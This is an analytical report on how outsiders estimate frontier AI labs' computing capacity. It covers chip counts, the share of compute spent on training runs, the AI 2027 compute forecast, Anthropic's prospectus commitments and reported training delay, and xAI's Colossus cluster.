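Demand then grew further. In April, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people at several frontier labs worried they had bought too little compute. A lab short of compute has to choose between its customers and its research, and a chip count doesn't show which it chose. A lab can also have the chips for a training run and decide to wait, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

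Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log how many GPU-hours each workload uses and publish totals by category. In their hypothetical example, a lab uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable. If governments and companies agreed to slow AI development, the same lab might use 20% for this and 51% to serve customers. A lab could therefore cut its research this much without giving up any chips. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also includes compute allocation among the things it thinks the public should be able to track.

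### Final runs and everything before them

R&D compute is much larger than the compute used to train a finished model. Before the final training run, which produces the version that people use, a lab tries out ideas on small models, generates training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu tried to measure how much of the R&D budget went to final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

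They took R&D compute spending for the two Chinese companies from the share-sale documents, and used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. Then they listed the models that each company had released in a period of the same length starting one quarter later, since companies pay for the computing some months before a release. Few developers say what a training run cost, so Denain and Wu mostly estimated this from its size:

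cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This is the training-run formula turned around. It converts the arithmetic back into hours of chip time, and then into rent at $1.50 to $3 an hour. A simulation with 50,000 random draws carried the uncertainty through to the results:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
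|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final runs were a minority of R&D spending at all three, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either of the others. The exact percentages are less certain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the cost of developing them.

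The estimated share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs depends on an assumption about accounting. Documents shown to investors listed $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, so this was one year's portion of a larger cost. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion, and added $3 billion for training to get a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total was $7 billion and final runs were about 7% of it. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were projections.

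A more important complication is that the study measures money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix mistakes, and chips sit idle between runs. Suppose that final runs take 10% of the spending at 35% utilisation and everything else takes 90% at 15%. The final runs' share of the arithmetic is then:

(0.10 × 0.35) ÷ (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 21%

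This is still a minority, but it is twice the share of spending.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. If so, final training runs should make up a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A follower that can skip experiments could train a bigger model than an analyst would expect from its chip count.

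Multiplying the two splits gives a rough estimate of how much a company-wide count overstates the compute used in final runs. If half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D and a tenth of that went to final runs, as in 2024, then final runs used 5% of the total. OpenAI had about 384,000 H100e at the start of the year and 1.74 million at the end, which averages about 900,000 if the count grew at a constant percentage rate. Five percent of that is 45,000 H100e running all year. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, shared among all the models that OpenAI released.

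### More chips and a smaller run

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. In August it released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks but was probably trained with less compute. An observer who extrapolated from OpenAI's growing number of chips would have wrongly predicted an increase in training compute.

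Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how labs train models. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. From around September 2024, labs found that they could get much more out of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training, while post-training would still cost $2 million.

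OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers were waiting. Bigger models make each experiment slower and more expensive, and good practice tasks take time to design. OpenAI may well have had enough chips to do more, but it also needed time and good practice tasks.

Reinforcement learning also lowers the utilisation figure in the formula, because the model spends much of the run producing attempts. This is inference, which uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10%, the 100,000 H100s in the opening example would do only 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the original answer. Total training compute is therefore a poorer measure of how many chips a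 model used and for how long.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5, since the easy gains from post-training would run out once post-training took up a large part of the budget. GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 or more GPUs. If each counts as 2.53 H100e and the run lasted 90 days at 40% utilisation, training used at least 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, above the range for GPT-4.5. The 90 days are an assumption, and a run of under 65 days on 100,000 GPUs could fall within that range.

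### The Abilene site and the 20-trillion-parameter model

According to one claim from June 2026, the power capacity of OpenAI's Abilene data centre even implied that the model inside it had 15 to 20 trillion parameters.

The first difficulty is knowing how much power the site had. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. Five days later, Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 megawatts were operational. Epoch AI's current timeline gives 206 megawatts of IT power until late May, then 412 megawatts when the third and fourth buildings probably started operating. The site reached its full 824 megawatts in about November. Someone writing in June who counted the buildings that looked finished from the outside could have overestimated capacity by a factor of two.

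With the right figure, Abilene had about 509,000 H100e in June. Using all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A common rule of thumb connects this to the size of a model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. The rule has two unknowns on its right-hand side, so the same 90 days at Abilene could produce any of these models:

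| Parameters | Tokens of training data |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 260 trillion |
| 2 trillion | 130 trillion |
| 15 trillion | 17 trillion |
| 20 trillion | 13 trillion |

To estimate a model's size from its training compute, an analyst needs to know how the lab balances parameters against data. Dean's forecast uses a simple version of the usual rule, that parameters grow with the square root of compute, and gives about 10 trillion parameters for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Scaling this down to Abilene's 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP gives a little under 3 trillion. Dean appears to have rounded up generously, and his own starting figures would give less than 2 trillion for Abilene. By that rule, 15 to 20 trillion parameters would be far too many for the site.

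It would still be possible, because "parameters" can mean a model's total or only those in use at a time. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the rule of thumb. Dean gives the example of a model with 16 trillion parameters in total that uses 2 trillion at a time. Such a model would fit the June claim exactly, and training it would take about as much arithmetic per token as training an ordinary model with 2 trillion parameters.

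Memory doesn't settle the question either. At one byte per parameter, a model with 20 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Abilene had roughly 200,000 Blackwell chips in June, so it had room for many copies of such a model, as do many much smaller sites.

All of this assumes that OpenAI was using Abilene for one training run. insideHPC's *$15B OpenAI Data Center in Texas Will House up to 400,000 Blackwells* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Abilene would be the world's largest site for training models. But at an event there in September 2025, a speaker quoted by Fortune (2025) said that even the finished site would "not be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT". Both remarks can be true, since the chips can both train models and run them for users. A model of 15 to 20 trillion parameters was one of many things OpenAI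 could have been building, and the site's power was hardly any evidence for it over the others.

In Dean's forecast, the most capable model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, even as the company's compute doubles.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

That forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might automate its own AI research and develop superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Throughout the scenario, the company's chip supply determines how large its models are and how many AI researchers it can run at once. Dean's supplement estimates how many chips the company would have.

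He started with the world's stock of AI chips, which he put at 10 million H100e in early 2025. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow by a factor of 1.65, with memory and packaging as the main bottlenecks. Together, these would multiply the stock by about 2.25 each year, bringing it to 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.

He then estimated that OpenAI had about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, and assumed that the leading company would have 15–20% by the end of 2027. This larger share multiplies the leader's projected compute by four, on top of a roughly tenfold increase from growth in the world's stock.

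The last step divides the leader's compute among its uses. Dean assigned 40% to training runs from 2024 through 2026, with the share falling to 20% by the end of 2027 as automated research needed more chips for experiments. He calls this allocation a best guess but considers his forecasts of production and ownership "relatively informed".

The steps fit together in the forecast for Agent-1, a model that OpenBrain trains from July 2025 to February 2026:

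18 million H100e × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100e

Running these chips for eight months at 30% utilisation gives 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is Dean's figure. The calculation assumes that all 648,000 chips can contribute to the same model.

Later estimates allow a fairly direct comparison:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast or estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World's stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, of which 12–16 million were running |
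| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | 384,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 360,000 H100e | 209,000 |
| Leading company, 2025 average | 1 million H100e | About 900,000 for OpenAI |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold, or 11–15% of those running |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5's |

Dean's chip forecasts were good. The forecast for Anthropic was too high and falls outside Epoch AI's 90% interval, but the forecasts of the leading company's compute and share were close. The forecast for the end of 2027 still looks reachable. OpenAI's compute would have to grow from 1.74 million H100e by a factor of 2.9 to 3.4 a year to reach 15–20 million, and it grew faster than that in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which is in line with Dean's forecast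 of 10 gigawatts for the leading company.

The forecast for training runs was much less accurate. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) says that compute growth was mostly on pace, but its best guess is that nobody had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 took between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Dean's figure for Agent-1 was too high by a factor of 7 to 33. The group stresses that its uncertainty is extremely wide because labs keep these numbers secret.

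OpenAI had about as many chips as Dean expected but apparently used them differently. Dean's estimate that training runs would take 40% of compute was probably too high. Epoch AI's figures imply that final runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. Dean put research experiments at just 4%. The categories don't match perfectly, since Dean's training runs could include attempts that never led to a release, which Denain and Wu count with the experiments. But a gap this large is hard to explain by definitions alone.

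What counts as one run has also become less clear. The AI Futures Project thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably different continuations of the same base model. A lab that keeps training an existing model can use a lot of compute over time without ever starting the huge run that the forecast predicted.

Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions that the group graded were about compute. It gave them less than a proportional share of the weight in its overall score, which put AI progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group said most of its uncertainty about timing comes from what level of capability a given amount of compute produces. Chip counts alone therefore leave much of the timing uncertain. In February 2026, the group's adjusted projection was that the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By 10 November, it had published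 an update titled ["Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All"](AI Futures Project).

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects each world region's share of compute, says that it draws heavily on Dean's numbers. If the two forecasts agree about the world's total, that is mostly because they share an estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used investment and the distribution of compute to project about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. That projection also depends on an assumption about how companies divide their chips between training and other work, so it could be wrong for the same reason as Dean's.

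### How long a lab can outgrow the industry

Forecasts like Dean's rely on the leading labs taking a growing share of the world's chips, and this can't go on forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, the 20% share of OpenAI and Anthropic grows by a third each year, because their compute quadruples while the world's triples. The time it takes to double is:

ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) = 0.693 ÷ 0.288 ≈ 2.4 years

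After 5.6 years the labs would have every AI chip in the world. This calculation gives a rough estimate of when their growth has to slow to the industry's, and isn't a prediction that they will get every chip.

The answer is sensitive to the difference between two uncertain growth rates. The world's capacity grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022, while Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of 8-bit compute over a single recent year at 2.6. With the labs still quadrupling:

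| Growth of the world's compute per year | Years for the labs' share to double from 20% | Years until it would reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 3× | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 3.3× | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The labs' own growth rate is no more certain. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so their compute could be growing by factors of about 5.2 and 3.9. But if OpenAI's "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12 by the end of 2027, its power capacity will grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from three. The headroom would also run out sooner if the other leading labs kept up. The top five had about 38% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, and at the rates in Epoch AI's example they would reach 100% in 3.3 years.

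Once the headroom is gone, a lab can quadruple its compute only if the whole industry does. Epoch AI estimates that this would require spending on AI data centres and chips to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI thinks that annual doubling at that scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

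Labs could still train larger models after that, since the stock of chips would keep growing and algorithms would keep improving. But a forecaster who kept multiplying a lab's compute by four each year, when the world's total was only tripling, would overestimate the lab's compute by a factor of 2.4 after three years.

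## What companies say about their own computing capacity

Outsiders' estimates often start from a figure the company released. Epoch AI's count for OpenAI starts from the capacity in gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed, and its count of Trainium2 chips relies partly on what Amazon told investors. How much to trust such a figure depends on its intended audience and the consequences for the company if it is wrong.

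### Who hears a figure and what a mistake costs

| Kind of statement | Intended audience | Main cost of a false figure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post or interview | Anyone | Embarrassment | Musk's schedule for Colossus 2 |
| Investor memo | Current and possible investors | Lost trust, or a fraud claim | OpenAI's gigawatts |
| Earnings call | Shareholders and analysts | A lower share price, or a lawsuit | Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips |
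| Securities filing | Regulators and buyers of shares | Lawsuits, sometimes without proof of intent | Anthropic's contracts |

Companies write even private memos to persuade somebody, usually to invest, and whoever leaks one may have a motive too, so a leaked memo isn't necessarily more trustworthy than a public post. On an earnings call, analysts can ask follow-up questions, and shareholders can sue over a misleading answer.

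The strictest rules apply to a registration statement, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. People who buy the shares can sue over a materially false claim in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For the other kinds of statement, investors generally have to show that the company lied or was reckless.

The SEC doesn't check the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The pressure to be accurate comes from the buyers, who could sue over inaccuracies. By 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of up to $64 billion.

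Careful statements can be uninformative. For example, Nvidia said that one unnamed AI company had contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue. Accounting rules require companies to disclose large leases they have signed, but no rule requires them to disclose how many chips they have. So the most reliable documents tend to give dollar amounts rather than chip counts, which appear in online posts.

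### Altman's million GPUs and Musk's fifty million

In July 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of the year. He added, as a joke, that his team should now work out how to multiply that by 100.

Epoch AI later converted OpenAI's disclosed power into about 1.7 million H100e. That figure is higher than the number of GPUs, which is what Altman had promised, because each Blackwell GPU counts as 2.53 H100e. If OpenAI had only Hoppers and GB200s, its estimated power and compute at the end of 2025 imply roughly 820,000 Hoppers and 360,000 Blackwells, or about 1.2 million GPUs. The bottom of Epoch AI's interval would give only about 850,000 GPUs.

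Altman probably kept his promise, though "well over" is generous. The count depends heavily on the definition. Counting both pieces of silicon in each Blackwell, as Jensen Huang does, gives about 1.5 million, while counting only the GPUs that OpenAI added during 2025 gives 800,000 at most. The test relies mostly on another figure from OpenAI, although the estimate from its cloud spending is similar.

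The forecast was also fairly safe. With five months to go, OpenAI's suppliers must already have ordered most of the chips and started on the buildings. The forecast mostly described work already under way, so it deserved more weight than the joke in the same post.

Two days later, Elon Musk set a much larger target for xAI of 50 million H100e online within five years. The target isn't due until July 2030, so for now we can only check whether xAI is growing fast enough to meet it. The company had about 0.64 million H100e at the end of 2025 and would have to grow 2.6-fold each year to reach 50 million. At that rate, it needed about 1.3 million by late September 2026. By Musk's own figures, it had about 1.7 million across both Colossus sites, which put it ahead of the required pace.

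To reach its target of 50 million H100e by 2030, Musk's company would only need to match the recent growth of the world's 8-bit compute, which rose by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the world's compute kept growing that fast, which it may well not, the company would have about 3% of the total in 2030, the same share as at the end of 2025. At the efficiency of a GB200, 50 million H100e would need about 41 gigawatts of IT power, although Musk expected later chips to be more efficient.

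Neither target included a word about what the company would do with the chips.

### OpenAI's memo about its rival

OpenAI told investors in a 2026 memo that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic had 1.4. Epoch AI used the memo in its estimate of Anthropic's chips.

OpenAI had an obvious reason to make the gap in computing capacity look large, because it was spending far more than Anthropic and needed its investors to see this as an advantage. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the newsletter writer taekim wrote that Altman increasingly looked right and that Anthropic would probably be hurt by underestimating demand.

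Anthropic had a reason to be comfortable with a low estimate of its computing capacity. People could cite the 1.4-gigawatt figure as evidence that the company was weak, but also that it was prudent. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a New York Times conference that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, which Taekim took to mean OpenAI. In February Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of the others. If Anthropic never disputed the 1.4-gigawatt figure, that would therefore be poor evidence that the figure was right.

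OpenAI couldn't safely make up a number, though. Microsoft, for example, has invested in both companies and rents computers to both, so it could have recognised a wild exaggeration. It is also unclear how OpenAI arrived at the number. It may have had good information from suppliers, or it may have used the same satellite images and paid research as outside analysts. In the second case, the memo would only repeat outsiders' estimates and wouldn't be independent evidence for them.

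Epoch AI's range for Anthropic allows for an error of about the same proportion in either direction, but an analyst who suspected OpenAI of understating the figure would move the middle of the range up. If the memo's figure was 15% too low, Anthropic had about 1.65 gigawatts, or 1.42 million H100e instead of 1.19 million. But Anthropic's reported spending suggests a figure well below 1.19 million, so Epoch AI has evidence besides OpenAI's memo for its conclusion that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025.

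The memo's figure has since appeared elsewhere. An October newsletter by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, opens with a chart showing Anthropic growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. The chart would confirm the memo's figure only if its data came from a source other than the memo.

Investors also received changing forecasts for OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company's compute target rose by 43% between February and July. In August, The Information's sources put OpenAI's expected spending before 2030 at about $750 billion, up from an earlier $665 billion. These forecasts may cover different years or different costs, and OpenAI has made no public filing that would help outsiders reconcile them.

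### From $517 billion to $900.9 billion in nine weeks

Anthropic did make a public filing, and for a while it seemed to make matters worse. These are the main totals that people gave for its compute commitments in the autumn of 2026:

| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | $517 billion | Deals that were public or had leaked |
| 21 October | Up to $750 billion | A draft of the prospectus, including deals still under negotiation |
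| 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud contracts in the prospectus |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | A group of signed deals, plus an estimate for later TPUs |
| 28 October | About $800 billion | One reader's total from the prospectus |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

Taken as one series, the totals rise by 74% in nine weeks. Most of that rise comes from differences in what people counted.

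The Information published the first total of Anthropic's computing deals, before any filing was available. According to 龙's Wallstreetcn article *IPO前的军备竞赛*, The Information added up public statements and earlier reports of deals signed since October 2025, and the deals came to at least 14.8 gigawatts and a possible $517 billion over about ten years. 龙 warned that Anthropic might have other, undisclosed deals and might not use everything it had signed for. In the article's headline, Anthropic is still behind OpenAI, but the comparison is between Anthropic's signed contracts and the 30 gigawatts that OpenAI hoped to have by 2030.

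The draft prospectus leaked next. Parekh listed the parts of its $750 billion, which included up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating.

The prospectus became public on 26 October, and Fortune published two different totals from it the same day. Forlini added $417 billion of deals to an estimate of $125–150 billion for TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had left that estimate out of its table of commitments. Forlini also dated the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which looks wrong because Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started.

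The other total came from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, who reported at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Of the $475 billion, $389.9 billion was for four suppliers. The parts seem to be:

114.5 (Google) + 110.0 (Amazon) + 44.9 (Microsoft) + 120.5 (SpaceX) = $389.9 billion

The first three are minimums, but Forlini describes the SpaceX figure as "up to" $120.5 billion. So Kahn's "at least" apparently includes a maximum.

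*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion two days later. Adding the $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of unstarted leases at the end of June to about $245 billion from later agreements gives a similar figure, about $832 billion. But Global Data Center Hub points out that the filing's categories overlap, so the true total should be lower.

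Anthropic's October prospectus left the total for its compute commitments blank. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, gave the total as $895.4 billion, for purchases and leases signed up to 30 September and afterwards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that the amendment of 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion.

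Only comparisons of the same quantity at two dates show real growth, and that growth is still large. Minimum purchases rose almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, and leases that had not yet started rose more than sixfold. The total then rose by $5.5 billion in eight days of November.

The $900.9 billion total is also a poor guide to how much computing capacity Anthropic will have soon. Only $70.7 billion, or 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $70.7 billion is itself hard to convert into a number of chips. It would cover a year's rent on 4 million H100e at $2 an hour each or 8 million at $1, but some of it will pay for power and buildings instead.

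Anthropic's contracts differ in how firmly they bind it, which affects their value as costly signals. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion of signed contracts for Anthropic, of which it classes $441.7 billion as non-cancellable and $218 billion as partly cancellable. Even the non-cancellable deals with those three suppliers can be ended in some cases, for instance if a supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Nobody has published the cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's $730.4 billion in contracts.

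This is very different from what Anthropic expected. In December 2025 it told investors that it would spend $180 billion renting servers by 2029, and Amodei said publicly that the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it had about a 90% chance of exceeding. The plan lasted less than a year, but there is no reason to think that he was insincere.

### What the prospectus reveals about strategy

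Anthropic also used the prospectus to explain things that nobody could have worked out from its chips. One is how it divides its compute. Most of the $8.9 billion that it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers, by the estimate of Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for the cost of serving customers fits this, at 27% of the total. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of compute and infrastructure for R&D. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.)

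R&D's share of Anthropic's compute seems to have risen from about 60% in 2025 to around 70%. This is surprising because Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was $16.3 billion and it says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so an outsider could easily have assumed that research was getting a smaller share.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also names its plan for its own infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, and says it expects the plan to save money in the long run and make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it. Partners will find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment inside them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts.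 According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Direct should gradually replace this short-term compute.

A chip count would almost completely miss a change in whether Anthropic rents TPUs from Google or leases them through a partner, because the TPUs do the same work for Anthropic and its total in a table of users stays the same. Estimates based on finished roofs in satellite images, like Epoch AI's for Indiana, will more often count chips that aren't there if Anthropic finishes more buildings before ordering the chips for them.

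Outsiders had already seen parts of the plan. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced a joint venture with Anthropic and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to build data centres for Anthropic to lease. Two days later, Epoch AI published its account of the debt behind the TPU leases and the Fluidstack sites. Outsiders could tell from these that Anthropic was moving into dedicated buildings, but not that it meant to delay the larger spending on chips, or how much it wanted to be independent of its suppliers.

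Some of the power and building contracts run for 20 years, while Anthropic's leases on Broadcom equipment last five. Anthropic has therefore committed to running a great many computers into the 2040s without committing to any particular kind. The long contracts are good evidence that it expects to stay in the business, but they are hardly any evidence about its next model.

Anthropic stated more directly in its November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, a threshold in its safety policy. Mowshowitz concluded from the October version that the company's core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would not slow down on its own because it thought pacing had to cover the whole industry.

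### The training run that didn't start

Within about a month of the October filing, Anthropic had voluntarily slowed down, at least a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the parameters, which somebody could steal). He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported the news the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

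Anthropic's commitments rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in the same month that the run should have started. These facts are consistent because Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a contract signed in November 2026 is mostly for compute in 2028. But someone who looked only at the contracts would have concluded that the company was speeding up.

Satellites would have done no better. Their images can show buildings and cooling units, and these don't change when a lab postpones a run. Heat might give it away if the chips sat idle, but idleness would be very expensive. Suppose that the run needed 100,000 GB200s, or 253,000 H100e. At $2 per H100e-hour, leaving them unused for six weeks would waste:

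253,000 × 1,008 hours × $2 ≈ $510 million

A company that was paying extra for short-term compute would surely use the chips to serve customers or run other experiments instead, so the site would use nearly as much power as before.

Someone with much finer data might have been able to tell training from serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between computing and waiting for each other, which can make a site's power use swing by megawatts within seconds. Serving customers produces a smoother pattern, and utilities and data centre operators could notice the difference. Anthropic's suppliers were the best-placed observers, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into how its business runs.

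Even observers who might see that no huge job was running in late November would have had trouble recognising a delay, because labs have gaps between big runs anyway. To know that this run was late, they needed to know when Anthropic had planned to start it, and no contract or permit gave that date. Faulty chips or unfinished software would also have produced the same gap as a decision about safety.

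In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risks very small would probably take many years of slowdown. A slowdown that long would probably show up in chip orders and half-finished sites. A six-week pause might not, because six weeks is shorter than the usual wait between the sale of a chip and its first use.

The evidence for the delay is Amodei's statement in an essay, which is normally one of the weaker kinds of disclosure. This one is stronger than most because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and a false claim about its next model could lead to a lawsuit. But the announcement doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relayed.

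Outsiders may soon not have to take companies' claims about their computing capacity on trust. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent people with access much like an employee's. These evaluators could ask to see the original schedule, which people who only count chips can't do.

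## When plans change after the chips are installed: xAI's Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, to develop its own model, Grok. In May 2026, SpaceX, the new owner of Colossus, rented the entire cluster to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI. This was a much larger change than Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run in November 2026.

### A cluster built for Grok

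xAI built the first part of Colossus in 2024, inside a former appliance factory. The work took 122 days, according to the registration statement that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public in 2026. Soon after the cluster opened, employees of a competing data centre company flew over it several times in a propeller plane and photographed it. The Information, which reported the flight, wrote that the speed of construction had "sparked anxiety and confusion" among leaders at rivals such as OpenAI.

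On 7 March 2025, xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for a second site, Colossus 2. By 22 August, SemiAnalysis could count 119 air-cooled chillers there. It converted them into about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s, and pointed out that xAI had done in six months what had taken OpenAI and its partners 15. (The estimate was a good one. Musk's own count a year later included 110,000 GB200s.)

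People took all this as evidence that Musk wanted Grok to be one of the world's best models. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2026 that Colossus had been "one of the clearest signs" that xAI meant to compete seriously with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

This inference was reasonable because xAI, unlike Google or Meta, had few other uses for so many chips, and it had hardly any rental business in 2025. Musk was also saying much the same in public.

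### The 11% report

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. In March, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. In April, Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors. He called the training performance of its computers "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

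The Information reported the number and credited Business Insider with the earlier report on the memo. A person who had seen the data said that xAI, with around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, had recently reached a "Model Flops Utilization" of about 11%. This is the utilisation in the training-run formula, and it measures achieved speed. A researcher at a rival company called 11% "appallingly low", but added that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

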